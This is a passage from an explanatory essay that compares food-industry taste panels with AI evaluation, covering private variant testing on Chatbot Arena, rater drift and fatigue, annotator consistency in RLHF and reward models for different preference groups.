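On Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, developers could test several unreleased models under code names, see the scores privately and release only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how much this helped the developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

The researchers collected 5,864 of the site's two-model comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. The answers pointed to 27 private models from Meta before it released Llama 4, plus 16 more on the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They also pointed to ten private models from Google. The counts are approximate because the models' answers about their makers are sometimes wrong.

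In the researchers' simulation, choosing the best of 20 variants raised the expected score by about 50 points, though a summary box in the paper contradicts the main text by giving 100 points for ten variants. Much of that gain may not be luck, because the simulated variants differed in quality. The appendix gives the standard error of an Arena score as about 347/√n after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. For 50 identical models, its approximate formula puts the winner's expected score 17.7 points above its true quality, which is too high. The exact multiplier of the standard error for 50 draws is 2.25, which gives 14 points. For Meta's 27 variants, the figure would be 13.

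The appendix also covers variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The best of 27 would score about 42 points above their average. The correction factor is 400 / (400 + 40) ≈ 0.91, so about 38 of those points would be genuine and 4 would be luck.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model to the site. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not surprising. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

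LMArena, which operates the site, disputed the findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the researchers had chosen the spread of quality in the simulation themselves, and that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this advantage fades as new votes arrive. It also said that any developer could test privately under a policy public since March 2024, and promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrived.

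The operators are largely right about luck. Their figure of 11 points is close to the 14 calculated above, and both are far below 50 or 100. An advantage of this size can still lift a model past several rivals when scores are close together, and it shrinks only as new votes arrive. If the site pools 3,000 old votes with 3,000 new ones, about half the advantage remains.

The criticism of unequal testing is stronger. A developer with 27 variants can pick the one Arena's voters like best, but a developer with one model has no such choice. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs. Arena's operators see this kind of search as a benefit and wrote on X, as The Decoder reported, that helping models fit the preferences of millions of people was a good thing. That depends on whether Arena's voters want what other users want, which new votes on the same site cannot show.

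One experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests that gains on Arena-style questions may not extend elsewhere. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70 percent, the model's win rate against a rival on Arena questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. Arena's operators object that an AI judge, not human voters, decided the comparisons.

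### Two versions of Llama 4

The Llama 4 release in April 2025 showed how much the choice of variant could matter. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that Meta entered an experimental version of its Maverick model, tuned for conversation, which placed second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The downloadable version was a different model and ranked 32nd on April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which adds that score differences between models were often marginal.

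Luck cannot explain a drop of 30 places between two different models. The episode resembles a company winning a taste test with one recipe and selling another. In a statement that Willison quotes, the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to suit human preferences. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid this. Meta had also put "Experimental" in the model's name.

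The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Its April 30 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a developer who wants a score published before the full release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. Scores from private testing count as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive after release.

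The later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets developers test as many variants as the system's capacity allows and see the results privately, so private selection remains possible. Singh and colleagues had asked for a strict limit, such as three variants at a time, and for publication of every score. Neither version of the policy states how many fresh votes are enough, or whether Arena then discards the earlier ones. Arena has discarded votes at least once. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast on or after July 1, without giving a reason.

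### Confirming the winner on a fresh panel

Product developers correct for a lucky winner by testing it again on a fresh panel. The new tasters had no part in choosing the recipe, so chance is as likely to lower its score as to raise it. In the earlier example, the winner that scored 6.91 would score 6.73 on average across fresh panels of 100, though a single retest could still miss the true value by about 0.35 points in either direction.

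The remedy works only if the company doesn't use the fresh panel to choose again. If it retests three equally good finalists and reports the highest new score, that score will be about 0.15 points too high. A fresh panel also won't correct any bias it shares with the first, such as sippers' taste for sweeter drinks.

AI researchers do the equivalent when they score a chosen model on questions that played no part in the choice. Hu and Tang found that scoring both the original and the final version on 64 fresh questions removed the bias in the measured gain on average, though single estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points. Careful studies already report scores on fresh questions, but automatic tuning tools often display the score they used for selection. When selection used 16 questions, that score overstated the gain by 26 points for GEPA and 7 points for MIPROv2, two popular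 tools.

Arena's fresh votes are the closest match to a new consumer panel, although they arrive after release, when a food company would already have the product in shops. A developer who picks answers with a reward model can't check them by running that reward model again, because it normally gives the same answer the same score. The check has to come from a different judge, such as the people who compared the tuned models' summaries in OpenAI's 2020 experiment.

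## Do raters stay reliable as they keep rating?

A retest on a fresh panel is useful only if the new scores mean the same as the old ones, and often they don't. Panels that rate products for months can gradually change how they use the scale, which sensory scientists call panel drift. Within a single session, people also become less sensitive or less careful as they rate more samples (panel fatigue). Food scientists have studied both problems for decades, but the evidence on people who label data for AI is newer and more limited.

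### How a panel's scale shifts

ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2012), the international standard for monitoring trained panels, defines panel drift as a panel becoming more or less sensitive, or picking up a bias, so that it rates a constant reference product at a different point on the scale.

The standard recommends checking a panel by serving it a small set of samples that differ clearly in at least eight attributes, with two or three servings of each. For example, two tasters might each rate the sweetness of two yoghurts three times.

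| | First yoghurt | Second yoghurt | Standard deviation of repeats | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taster 1 | 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8 | 1 | 13.5 |
| Taster 2 | 3, 5, 7 | 4, 6, 8 | 2 | 0.4 |

The standard deviation measures repeatability, which is how closely a taster's scores for the same sample match. F measures discrimination by dividing the variation between the yoghurts by the variation among repeats. With so few scores, F must exceed 7.7 to be statistically significant, so only Taster 1 can reliably tell the yoghurts apart. The panel leader also checks whether tasters agree about the differences between samples. A taster who disagrees with the panel may be right, and ISO notes that some of these tasters have superior ability.

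None of these statistics reveals a drift that the whole panel shares. If everyone scores every yoghurt one point higher in June than in March, the standard deviations and F values stay the same. The panel leader therefore has to track the score of an unchanging reference sample over time.

Suppose a panel gives recipe A an average liking score of 7.0 in March and recipe B 7.2 in June. In both months it also rates an unchanged control, whose score rises from 6.5 to 7.0. Recipe A beats the control by 0.5 points and B beats it by 0.2. Relative to the control, A is better by 0.3 points, although B has the higher score.

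This correction assumes that the drift raised all scores equally and that the control did not change in storage. It also adds random error, because it uses four averages instead of two. If each average comes from 100 separate tasters and has a standard error of 0.18, the corrected gap of 0.3 has a standard error of 0.36 and could easily be due to chance. The error is usually smaller if the same people taste the recipe and the control together.

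### Training tasters to fixed targets

Panel leaders can also reduce differences in how tasters use the scale by teaching them what score each sample should get. Castura, Findlay and Lesschaeve tested this with red wine in *Monitoring calibration of descriptive sensory panels using distance from target measurements* (2005). An experienced panel first rated 20 wines, and its ratings became the targets. Two panels of eight inexperienced tasters then spent five weeks learning to rate 31 attributes, such as cherry aroma and bitterness, on scales from 0 to 100. They tasted five wines per session, and for half of the 20 wines they sometimes saw the range of acceptable answers.

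Over ten training days, the average distance from the target fell from 19.9 to 8.3 points in one panel and from 18.9 to 8.3 in the other. In the last session, 60 percent of all scores fell within the acceptable range, though individual tasters ranged from 40 to 90 percent. The method can also be used to identify tasters who need retraining, such as one who accounted for nearly half of a panel's total error on pungent flavour in one session.

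Distance from the target is a proxy score, and tasters can improve it without tasting any better. If the targets all lie in one part of the scale, a taster can get close to them by always answering there. Castura and colleagues therefore recommend also checking whether tasters can tell samples apart. Their study followed the panels only through training, so it doesn't show how long the calibration lasts. *Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation* recommends regular refresher training, but says some differences between tasters are likely to remain because they are biological.

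### How often do researchers check their panels?

*Review on characteristics of trained sensory panels in food science* (Djekic, Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) covers 179 trained panels in recent papers from 16 journals. About 12 percent of the papers had validated the panel's training, and about 20 percent reported any measure of the panel's performance. More than 80 percent did not report how long the training took. (One sentence in the review gives 12 percent as the share *without* validation, but the abstract and the surrounding text contradict it.)

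These figures probably make the field look worse than it is. The review left out the two main sensory science journals because papers in them describe their methods better, and some researchers may have checked their panels without reporting it. The figures cover only published research, so they don't show how often food companies check their own panels.

Tests of wine judges show that even experts can be inconsistent. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) analysed four years of results from a competition with 65 to 70 judges a year. Each panel of four judges received 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle, which the judges did not know were repeats. Only about 10 percent of the judges kept their scores for the repeated wine within one medal group. Another 10 percent sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold.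 Judges were more consistent about the wines they disliked.

A later paper by Hodgson, *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?* (2009), proposed a minimum standard based on kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge's two sets of scores match 85 percent of the time and would match 50 percent of the time by chance, kappa is (0.85 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.7. Hodgson used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses and suggested that an expert should score at least 0.7. Fewer than 30 percent of the judges in two studies did.

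The judges' scores in the 2008 study were unstable even over a short period. They tasted all three samples in one set of wines, so drift over months cannot explain the result.

### What a long session does to ratings

Ratings change during a session for several reasons. Tasters become less sensitive to a flavour they keep tasting (sensory adaptation), and traces of one sample can affect the taste of the next (carry-over). A sample can also seem worse after a better one, and tasters may stop paying attention. Liking scores alone rarely show which of these caused the change.

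Yoon, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Test Location and Sample Number on the Liking Ratings*, had 287 Korean women rate a vegan ramen, either as their only sample or along with two or four others. Some ate in a laboratory, and others cooked at home and tried one sample a day. The ramen scored 7.2 as the only sample but 6.4 when people also rated others. In the laboratory, it scored 7.3 when tasted first and 5.4 when tasted fifth. At home, its position in the order made no significant difference.

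For an almond drink in the same study, however, the number of samples did not significantly affect the score, and in the laboratory people liked it most when they tasted it last. It was clearly the best of the four drinks, so it may have tasted better after the weaker ones. A company therefore can't correct for fatigue by adding a fixed amount to every late sample's score.

Only about nine people tasted the ramen fifth in the laboratory, so the 5.4 is imprecise. Participants also chose which group to join, and people willing to try five ramens may differ from those who chose one.

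A larger set of tests confirms that a sample usually scores higher when it is tasted first. *The First Position Effect* (2014), a conference poster by Brömlage, Strack and Volkmer, combined 80 consumer tests and found that the first sample scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than later ones. The effect was as strong in experienced participants as in new ones. It was smaller in trained panels' ratings of overall intensity, at about a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers concluded that the effect has a physical cause, which is that the palate is rested for the first sample.

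A rested palate probably doesn't fully explain why tasters prefer the first sample. In *Order in Choice*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009) told 142 people they would taste different wines but gave each person the same wine two to five times. With two samples, about 70 percent preferred the first. With four or five, people who knew more about wine also tended to favour the last sample, which a tired palate cannot explain. The researchers suggest that knowledgeable tasters kept comparing each new wine with their current favourite, which gave later wines a better chance of being chosen.

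Tasting order can bias professional judges too. *Serial position bias among experts* (Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego, 2025) found that the judges of the television baking contest *The Great British Bake Off* favour the first dish in blind tastings.

Serving order can change how researchers classify people. In *Clustering method and stimulus presentation order shift sweet liking phenotype distributions*, 63 percent of participants counted as "sweet likers" if they rated a strong sugar solution first, compared with 39 percent if they rated it last.

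### Serving orders, rinses and session limits

Food companies cannot eliminate the advantage of coming first, but they can share it equally among the samples. ISO describes a design called a Williams Latin square. For four samples, it uses these orders:

| Taster | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | D | A | C |
| 3 | C | A | D | B |
| 4 | D | C | B | A |

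Every sample appears once in each position. Each sample also comes directly after every other sample once, which balances carry-over from one sample to the next.

Suppose two ramens, A and B, both deserve a 6.4, and whichever comes first gains 0.8 points. If A always comes first, it scores 7.2 and B scores 6.4. If each comes first half the time, both average 6.8, so the comparison is fair but both scores are still too high. For this reason, Brömlage and colleagues recommend separate benchmarks for samples tasted alone and samples tasted in a series. They also suggest starting with a dummy sample and ignoring its score. The dummy sample helps when a company wants to sort people by taste, because balancing the order only makes the averages comparable.

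The evidence for rinsing is weaker. Vickers, Morris and Savaria (2008), in *Effectiveness of palate cleansers for evaluating sourness*, had 40 people rate five orange drinks in each of four sessions, with crackers, carrots, water or nothing between drinks. People told the levels of sourness apart equally well in all four sessions, and sourness neither built up nor faded. The drinks tasted more sour after carrots or water than after crackers, so the effect of changing the cleanser between tests could be mistaken for drift. The result may not hold for flavours that linger longer, such as chilli.

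There is no universal limit on the number of samples. Yoon and colleagues report that researchers usually recommend five or six in a laboratory session and one or two in a home-use test, although one study found no harm from 12. Djekic and colleagues cite recommendations of five to 15 for trained panels. The contrast between the ramen and the almond drink suggests that a suitable limit depends on the product. Spreading samples over several days avoids much of the problem but takes longer and gives the company less control over how people prepare them.

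### Preferences between identical samples

Researchers test how many stated preferences are real by serving people two identical samples and asking which one they prefer. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave such pairs to more than 2,000 consumers. When the form had one "no preference" option, only about 30 percent of people given identical potato chips chose it. With two or three such options, the share rose to as much as 60 percent, so the form itself influences how many people state a preference.

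In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (2008), Kim, Lee and colleagues found that most people also stated preferences between identical samples of chips, orange juice and cookies. Asking for liking scores instead reduced these false preferences only slightly.

A company can use identical pairs as a baseline. Suppose 35 percent of people choose each of two identical samples and 30 percent have no preference. The company then gives 200 people two different recipes, and 90 choose A, 60 choose B and 50 have no preference. The baseline predicts 70, 70 and 60, so the usual chi-squared statistic is

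20²/70 + 10²/70 + 10²/60 = 8.8

This exceeds the 5 percent threshold of 6.0, which suggests the preferences are not just an effect of the test. If 72 people had chosen each recipe, 72 percent would still have stated a preference, but the result would have been close to the baseline. The calculation treats the baseline as exact, although it also comes from a sample. In *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, Christensen, Ennis and colleagues developed statistical tests for comparing the two sets of responses.

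A group can show a stable preference even when its members answer inconsistently. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, Lam, King and colleagues (2018) gave 90 people two kinds of chips and two fruit drinks, one with 7 percent sugar and the other with 8 percent, and tested their preferences in three ways. Even people who were consistent within one test often contradicted themselves in another, but the group preferred the saltier chips and the sweeter drink in all three.

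Some companies remove inconsistent tasters from the results. Quirk's, a market research magazine, describes a method that has people judge the same pair twice and typically excludes about 80 of 250 people. If people who can't tell the samples apart choose at random, half of them will be consistent by luck, so about another 80 guessers would remain in the results. Across 119 tests, the method found 13 significant differences that simpler procedures missed. But the people it excludes also buy the product, and a difference they can't taste may not affect what they buy.

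### Drift and fatigue in AI labelling

AI researchers have begun to use some of the same checks on annotators, the people who label their data. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two annotators marked which examples they found annoying. The researchers hid 80 repeats among the examples. One annotator gave the same label both times in 61 cases (76 percent) and the other in 67 (84 percent).

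One annotator also showed signs of drift, calling 5.6 percent of recent examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0 percent in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so it looks more like the annotator changed their standard between days than gradually tired. The items came in random order, so such a shift should affect all groups of papers about equally and distort comparisons between them less than it distorts the overall rate.

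*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) provides more direct evidence of fatigue. Three annotators labelled the sentiment of texts in several batches. In the training batch, they gave the same label about 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row on average. By the sixth and seventh batches, this had risen to 1.7 to 1.9. The increase was clear for two annotators, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where they produced more runs of five or more identical labels.

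Careless labelling would produce this pattern, but so could a change in the texts. If three labels are equally common and come in random order, runs of the same label have an average length of 1.5. If one label comes to cover 60 percent of the texts, with the rest split evenly, the average rises to about 1.8 even when the annotator is careful. Repeating some early texts in the later batches would help separate the two explanations.

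Annotators may also judge a text against the ones they have just read. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator noticed giving lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. Tasters show the same contrast effect, though the evidence here is one person's impression. The paper cites similar order effects in other labelling tasks, including hate speech (Beck et al., 2024). *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) examined how the design of a labelling task affects the models trained on its labels, and found signs of order and fatigue effects but had not yet tested for them.

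Developers can also cause a shift by rewriting the guidelines between batches. They could measure it by having annotators relabel some old items under the new rules.

The table compares the panel controls with what these labelling studies did.

| Panel control | Use in AI labelling | Evidence that it helps there |
|---|---|---|
| Blind duplicates | The antithesis study hid 80 repeats | They revealed inconsistency, but nobody tested whether they improve a model |
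| Random or balanced order | The antithesis and Estonian studies used random order | It makes comparisons between groups of items fairer, but single scores can still shift |
| Training before the main task | The sentiment study had a training batch | Agreement still fell in later batches |
| Fixed targets with feedback | None of these studies reports it | Untested here, though it worked for the wine panels |
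| Session limits | *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes assigning work according to fatigue and mood | The proposal assumes that tired annotators are less accurate |
| Identical pairs | None of these studies reports it | Untested here |

Rinsing has no obvious equivalent for people rating model answers, except perhaps a break. A developer could easily adopt identical pairs by showing raters the same answer twice and counting how many prefer one copy. The form would need a tie option. The eight-point scale that Anthropic used for its early models had none, so every rater would have to state a false preference.

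These labelling studies involved few annotators, who judged single texts rather than choosing between chatbot answers. They show that drift and fatigue can occur in text labelling, but not how large the effects are in RLHF.

### Which errors do more raters remove?

Hiring more raters reduces random errors, but not a drift that all the raters share. If individual scores have a standard deviation of σ and everyone's scores shift by δ, the average squared error of the mean of n raters is

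δ² + σ²/n

With σ = 1.8, raising n from 100 to 10,000 cuts the random part of the error from 0.18 points to 0.018 but leaves a shared shift of 0.5 points unchanged. If raters instead drift independently, some upwards and some downwards, their shifts largely cancel out as the panel grows.

RLHF has some protection against drift because raters usually compare two answers at the same time. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the answers' scores, so a rater who becomes equally harsher towards both still makes the same choice. A product tester gets similar protection by serving the control alongside the new recipe.

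Showing the answers in random order also keeps a preference for the first one from favouring either answer overall, though the preference still makes real differences look smaller. Suppose 73 percent of raters would choose the better answer if order had no effect. If their bias towards the first answer is as strong as the wine tasters' 70 percent, that share falls to about 70 percent.

Paired choices do not protect against drift in raters' tastes. Suppose raters come to favour longer answers, so that 60 percent choose the longer of two equally good ones. A million comparisons would measure that share precisely but would not bring it closer to 50 percent. The reward model would learn this bias, and optimization would then make the answers longer. A developer could detect the change by including the same pairs of answers in every batch and checking whether the share who choose the longer one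 rises.

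## Does it matter who is on the panel?

Even a large panel of rested, consistent tasters can mislead a company if its members like different things, because the product with the highest average score may be nobody's favourite.

### When the average describes nobody

Suppose half the buyers of a drink like it best with 4 percent sugar and the other half with 10 percent. Each group's liking is

liking = 8 − 0.15(s − s*)²

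where s is the percentage of sugar and s* is the group's favourite. The average of the two curves is

average liking = 6.65 − 0.15(s − 7)²

The best single drink therefore has 7 percent sugar and scores 6.65 with both groups, whereas two separate drinks would each score 8 with their own group. The company can't see the two groups in the average curve because it has the same shape as each group's own curve, only lower. A larger panel would just make the company more confident in 7 percent.

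Each group loses 0.15 × 3² = 1.35 points under the compromise. The loss grows with the square of the distance between the favourites, so it would be 0.15 points if they were 6 and 8 percent.

Paired choices can serve a minority worse than average scores do. Suppose 60 percent of buyers favour 4 percent sugar, and everyone reliably chooses the drink they like more. Average liking now peaks at 6.4 percent sugar, which the majority scores 7.1 and the minority 6.1. But if the company compares drinks with 4 to 10 percent sugar in pairs, the 4 percent drink beats every other with 60 percent of the votes. The Bradley-Terry model therefore ranks it first, although the minority would score it 2.6. Coca-Cola's research before New Coke also showed that some people can strongly oppose the winner.

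Real tasters do differ in this way. Yang, Kraft and colleagues, in *Sweet Liking Status and PROP Taster Status impact emotional response*, gave 175 people in Nottingham water and five sugar solutions of 3 to 36 percent. The whole panel's average liking peaked at 12 percent. The researchers then grouped people whose liking rose and fell in similar ways:

| Group | Share of people | Preference |
|---|---|---|
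| High sweet likers | 34 percent | 12 to 36 percent sugar over anything weaker |
| Medium sweet likers | 16 percent | 12 percent |
| Low sweet likers | 35 percent | 0 to 6 percent over 24 or 36 percent |
| Unclassified | 15 percent | No consistent pattern |

Only the medium group, 16 percent of the tasters, had a clear peak in liking at the same sugar level as the panel's average. Yet when the same people tasted iced tea, one recipe suited every group. Low sweet likers preferred the tea with 8 percent sugar to versions with 3 and 13 percent, and the other groups liked it about as much as the 13 percent version. Yang and colleagues suggest that familiarity may explain this, because iced teas in British shops contain about 7 to 9 percent sugar.

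An average can also make a new recipe look safer than it is. Markey, Lovegrove and Methven (2015), in *Sensory profiles and consumer acceptability of a range of sugar-reduced products*, gave 116 people in the UK unbranded regular and sugar-reduced versions of five products. On average, people liked the regular version significantly more for only two of them, baked beans and cola. But 45 percent belonged to a group that also preferred regular chocolate and juice. Another 27 percent preferred the regular version only for beans and jam, and 28 percent showed no significant preference for any product. A manufacturer looking only at the averages could have replaced its regular chocolate without noticing that nearly half the tasters liked the sugar-reduced version less.

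Such groups can look more distinct than they are, because researchers sort people by the same ratings they then compare. Suppose people rate two identical drinks, and random error gives the difference between their two ratings a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If researchers sort these people by which drink they scored higher, each group will seem to prefer its own drink by about 1.2 points on average.

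Asking the same people again is a good way to check whether differences in their preferences last. Cho (2017), a statistician at the research company Ipsos, describes a test in which a panel as a whole liked five prototypes about equally, but Ipsos's method split it into two groups with distinct preferences. By the third day of testing, the groups were much less well defined. Some of the original difference may have been luck, or people's tastes may have changed as they tried more samples.

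Group sizes also depend on the method. In Nottingham, the first round of sorting produced groups of 96, 57 and 22 people. After the researchers required each person's ratings to resemble their group's average, the groups had 61, 59 and 29 members, with 26 people left over.

### Selling several versions

Because tastes differ, many companies sell more than one version of a product. The best-known advocate of this is Howard Moskowitz, an American market researcher profiled in the New Yorker article *The Ketchup Conundrum* (Gladwell, 2004). In the 1970s Pepsi asked him to find the ideal sweetness for Diet Pepsi. He tested batches between 8 and 12 percent sweetness on hundreds of people, found no clear pattern and concluded that there was no single ideal.

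In 1986 Campbell's hired Howard Moskowitz to help its Prego spaghetti sauce compete with Ragú. He and the company's cooks made 45 sauces that differed in spiciness, thickness and other attributes. A trained panel described each one, and consumers in four cities each rated eight to ten of them on a scale from 1 to 100. Most people fell into one of three groups, which liked their sauce plain, spicy or extra-chunky. No supermarket sauce was extra-chunky at the time. Campbell's launched one around 1989, and over the next decade it earned hundreds of millions of dollars.

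Moskowitz's computer model shows what each group gives up when a company optimizes for another. The best recipe for one group scored 78 with that group but 67 and 57 with the other two. He told Gladwell that the best single coffee scored about 60 across all groups, while separate coffees scored 70 to 72. These are Moskowitz's own figures, and models tend to overestimate the scores of the recipes they pick as best. Prego's sales are stronger evidence, although the extra-chunky sauce also benefited from having no direct competitors.

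Moskowitz published the details of a similar study of perfume in *Sensory segmentation of fragrance preferences* (1986). He had 160 regular users rate 15 unbranded fragrances, and estimated how strong, sweet, flowery and spicy each person's ideal perfume would be. He then put people with similar ideals into three groups, which he named after the impact of the perfumes they liked.

| Group | Ideal strength | Ideal sweetness | Ideal floweriness | Ideal spiciness |
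|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low impact | 47 | 36 | 60 | 30 |
| Medium impact | 56 | 55 | 42 | 37 |
| High impact | 60 | 55 | 30 | 52 |
| Whole panel | 52 | 50 | 47 | 37 |

A perfume with the panel's ideal floweriness of 47 would be too flowery for the high-impact group and not flowery enough for the low-impact group.

The groups were hard to identify by other means. Moskowitz found some differences in age, but every group included people of all ages, incomes and levels of education. A panel can therefore match the market's demographics and still have the wrong mix of tastes. Asking people about their tastes is also unreliable. Moskowitz (1992) reported that groups based on actual liking were often polar opposites, while groups based on people's stated attitudes were more alike.

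Offering more versions of a product isn't always profitable. Gladwell reports that Heinz's share of the ketchup market kept growing despite dozens of gourmet competitors. He attributes this to Heinz's recipe, which appeals strongly to all five basic tastes, although Heinz also had a famous brand and a lower price.

### Customers who like products that fail

Some customers' enthusiasm is a bad sign for a product. *Harbingers of Failure* (Anderson, Lin and colleagues, 2015) studied loyalty-card records of 127,925 customers at a US convenience store chain, which introduced 8,809 new products during the study. All had passed the chain's initial tests, but only 40 percent were still on sale three years later.

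The researchers began with products launched between November 2003 and July 2004. For every customer who had bought at least two of them, they calculated what share of that customer's picks later failed. They then looked at who bought the next year's new products in their first 15 weeks. Sales to customers who had mostly picked successes made a product more likely to survive, while sales to "harbingers", for whom at least half of the earlier picks had failed, made it less likely.

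Among products with the same total sales, those that made half their sales to harbingers were about 31 percent less likely to succeed than those that made a quarter of their sales to them. The difference was 56 percent when the researchers identified harbingers by the new products these customers had bought at least three times. Repeat purchases usually count as evidence that people like a product, but using them to identify harbingers made sales to harbingers a stronger sign of failure.

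Knowing who the buyers were also improved forecasts. Predicting that every product would fail was correct 54.1 percent of the time. Using total early sales raised accuracy only to 55.0 percent, while separating those sales by type of customer raised it to 61.4 percent, which still left almost four products in ten wrongly predicted. Harbingers made up 56 percent of the customers the researchers could classify.

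Anderson and colleagues think that harbingers have unusual tastes, because they also bought more of the established products that few others wanted. In the MIT thesis *Low engagement and failed choices*, Wang proposes that harbingers put little thought into their choices. Careless buying could explain why a product does worse when harbingers account for more of a fixed number of sales, since fewer of those sales were then to careful buyers. It doesn't easily explain why extra sales to harbingers were a bad sign even when sales to everyone else stayed the same.

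The data come from one retailer, and the forecasts used three-year results for earlier products that the chain could not yet have known. But the pattern seems to extend beyond that chain. Simester, Tucker and Yang (2019) found in *The Surprising Breadth of Harbingers of Failure* that households in areas with many harbingers also bought unpopular products from a second retailer and donated to election candidates who were less likely to win.

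These customers were shoppers, not members of a test panel. A company could apply the finding to a panel by asking its members what they have bought before and checking whether a recipe's high score comes mainly from people who liked products that failed.

### Who rates AI answers?

The people who compare AI answers are usually paid annotators, often crowdworkers or contractors, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). Developers also collect choices from their users. Little else is publicly known about most rater pools. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the demographics of raters as an open question and notes that companies keep their practices private.

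*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that OpenAI, when training GPT-3, selected annotators who had a high rate of agreement with each other (76 percent). Anthropic's annotators agreed 63 percent of the time. Selecting for agreement suits a trained panel, whose members should all measure the same thing, but on a consumer panel it removes people with minority tastes. In the example with a 60–40 split, two random buyers choose the same drink 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time. A company could raise this to 100 percent by removing everyone who likes sweeter drinks from the panel.

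An agreement rate also doesn't show why people disagree. Raters would agree 76 percent of the time if they split 86 to 14 on every pair of answers, and 63 percent of the time if they split about three to one. In either case, the minority could have made mistakes or want something different.

Changing which raters count can change the result. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some close votes would probably have flipped with any smaller panel.

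Differences between demographic groups may be small, at least on some questions. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had 550 raters choose between two actions in a range of scenarios. People of different nationalities, ages and genders were about equally likely to choose the action that showed a given trait. But groups with similar averages can contain people who disagree strongly, as Moskowitz's perfume users did. A rater pool balanced by age and nationality may therefore still overrepresent some preferences.

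A varied pool also helps little if its members compare nearly identical answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that choices collected with existing methods cannot reveal certain preferences. A drinks company would have the same problem if it invited people with every kind of taste but served them only drinks with 7 percent sugar.

### Reward models for several groups

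Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's choices. According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the usual alternative is to group annotators by demographics or by their choices and train a reward model for each group. This approach resembles Moskowitz's method.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) builds reward models for individual countries, using only the comparisons on which a country's raters disagree with a general reward model. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) describes a method intended to infer different preferences without knowing which rater made which choice. *APPA* (2026) tunes one model to satisfy several groups fairly, but its tests used answers to opinion surveys and models with at most 3 billion parameters, far smaller than leading chatbots.

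The clearest measured gain is in the cost of data. Developers can save money by having an AI model guess what each person would choose, but the guesses are worse for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to decide whose real choices to collect. When the researchers gave priority to one chosen group and to people whom the AI model represented poorly, real choices for 20 percent of comparisons closed 75 to 86 percent of the gap between training on AI guesses alone and training on real choices alone. If AI guesses alone scored 60 and real choices alone scored 70, the mixture would score about 68. The score measures how well the trained model predicts people's preferences, so it doesn't show that users were more satisfied.

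Each group's theoretical ceiling falls slowly as the data is split among more groups. By Aouad and colleagues' formula, dividing 1,000 comparisons between two groups lowers it from 3.9σ to 3.7σ. The loss in practice may be much larger, because reward models learn little from so few comparisons.

A developer also has to match each user with the right model. Shoppers can pick their own sauce, but a chatbot's developer often has to guess what a user wants. In the example with two equal groups, a drink scores 8 with the group it suits and 2.6 with the other. If the developer guesses correctly with probability q, the average score is 8q + 2.6(1 − q), which exceeds the compromise's 6.65 only if q is above 0.75. The guess may also rest on a stereotype. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can respond to a user's demographic group without reflecting what people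 in that group actually prefer.

A more serious objection is that giving each group the answers it likes may reinforce false beliefs. If some raters wrongly think that a vaccine is dangerous, a reward model for their group may learn to give higher scores to answers that agree with them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* replies that developers need to represent diverse preferences but should not satisfy all of them, and suggests personalization within limits. For instance, a developer could require every answer to be accurate and let only tone, length and detail vary between groups.

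This reply works well where someone can check the facts. A single reward model doesn't avoid the problem either, because it may learn to favour a false belief for everyone if most raters share it. The limits are harder to set on moral and political questions, where people disagree about which answers are acceptable and the developer has to decide whose view prevails.

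## Do short tests predict liking over weeks of use?

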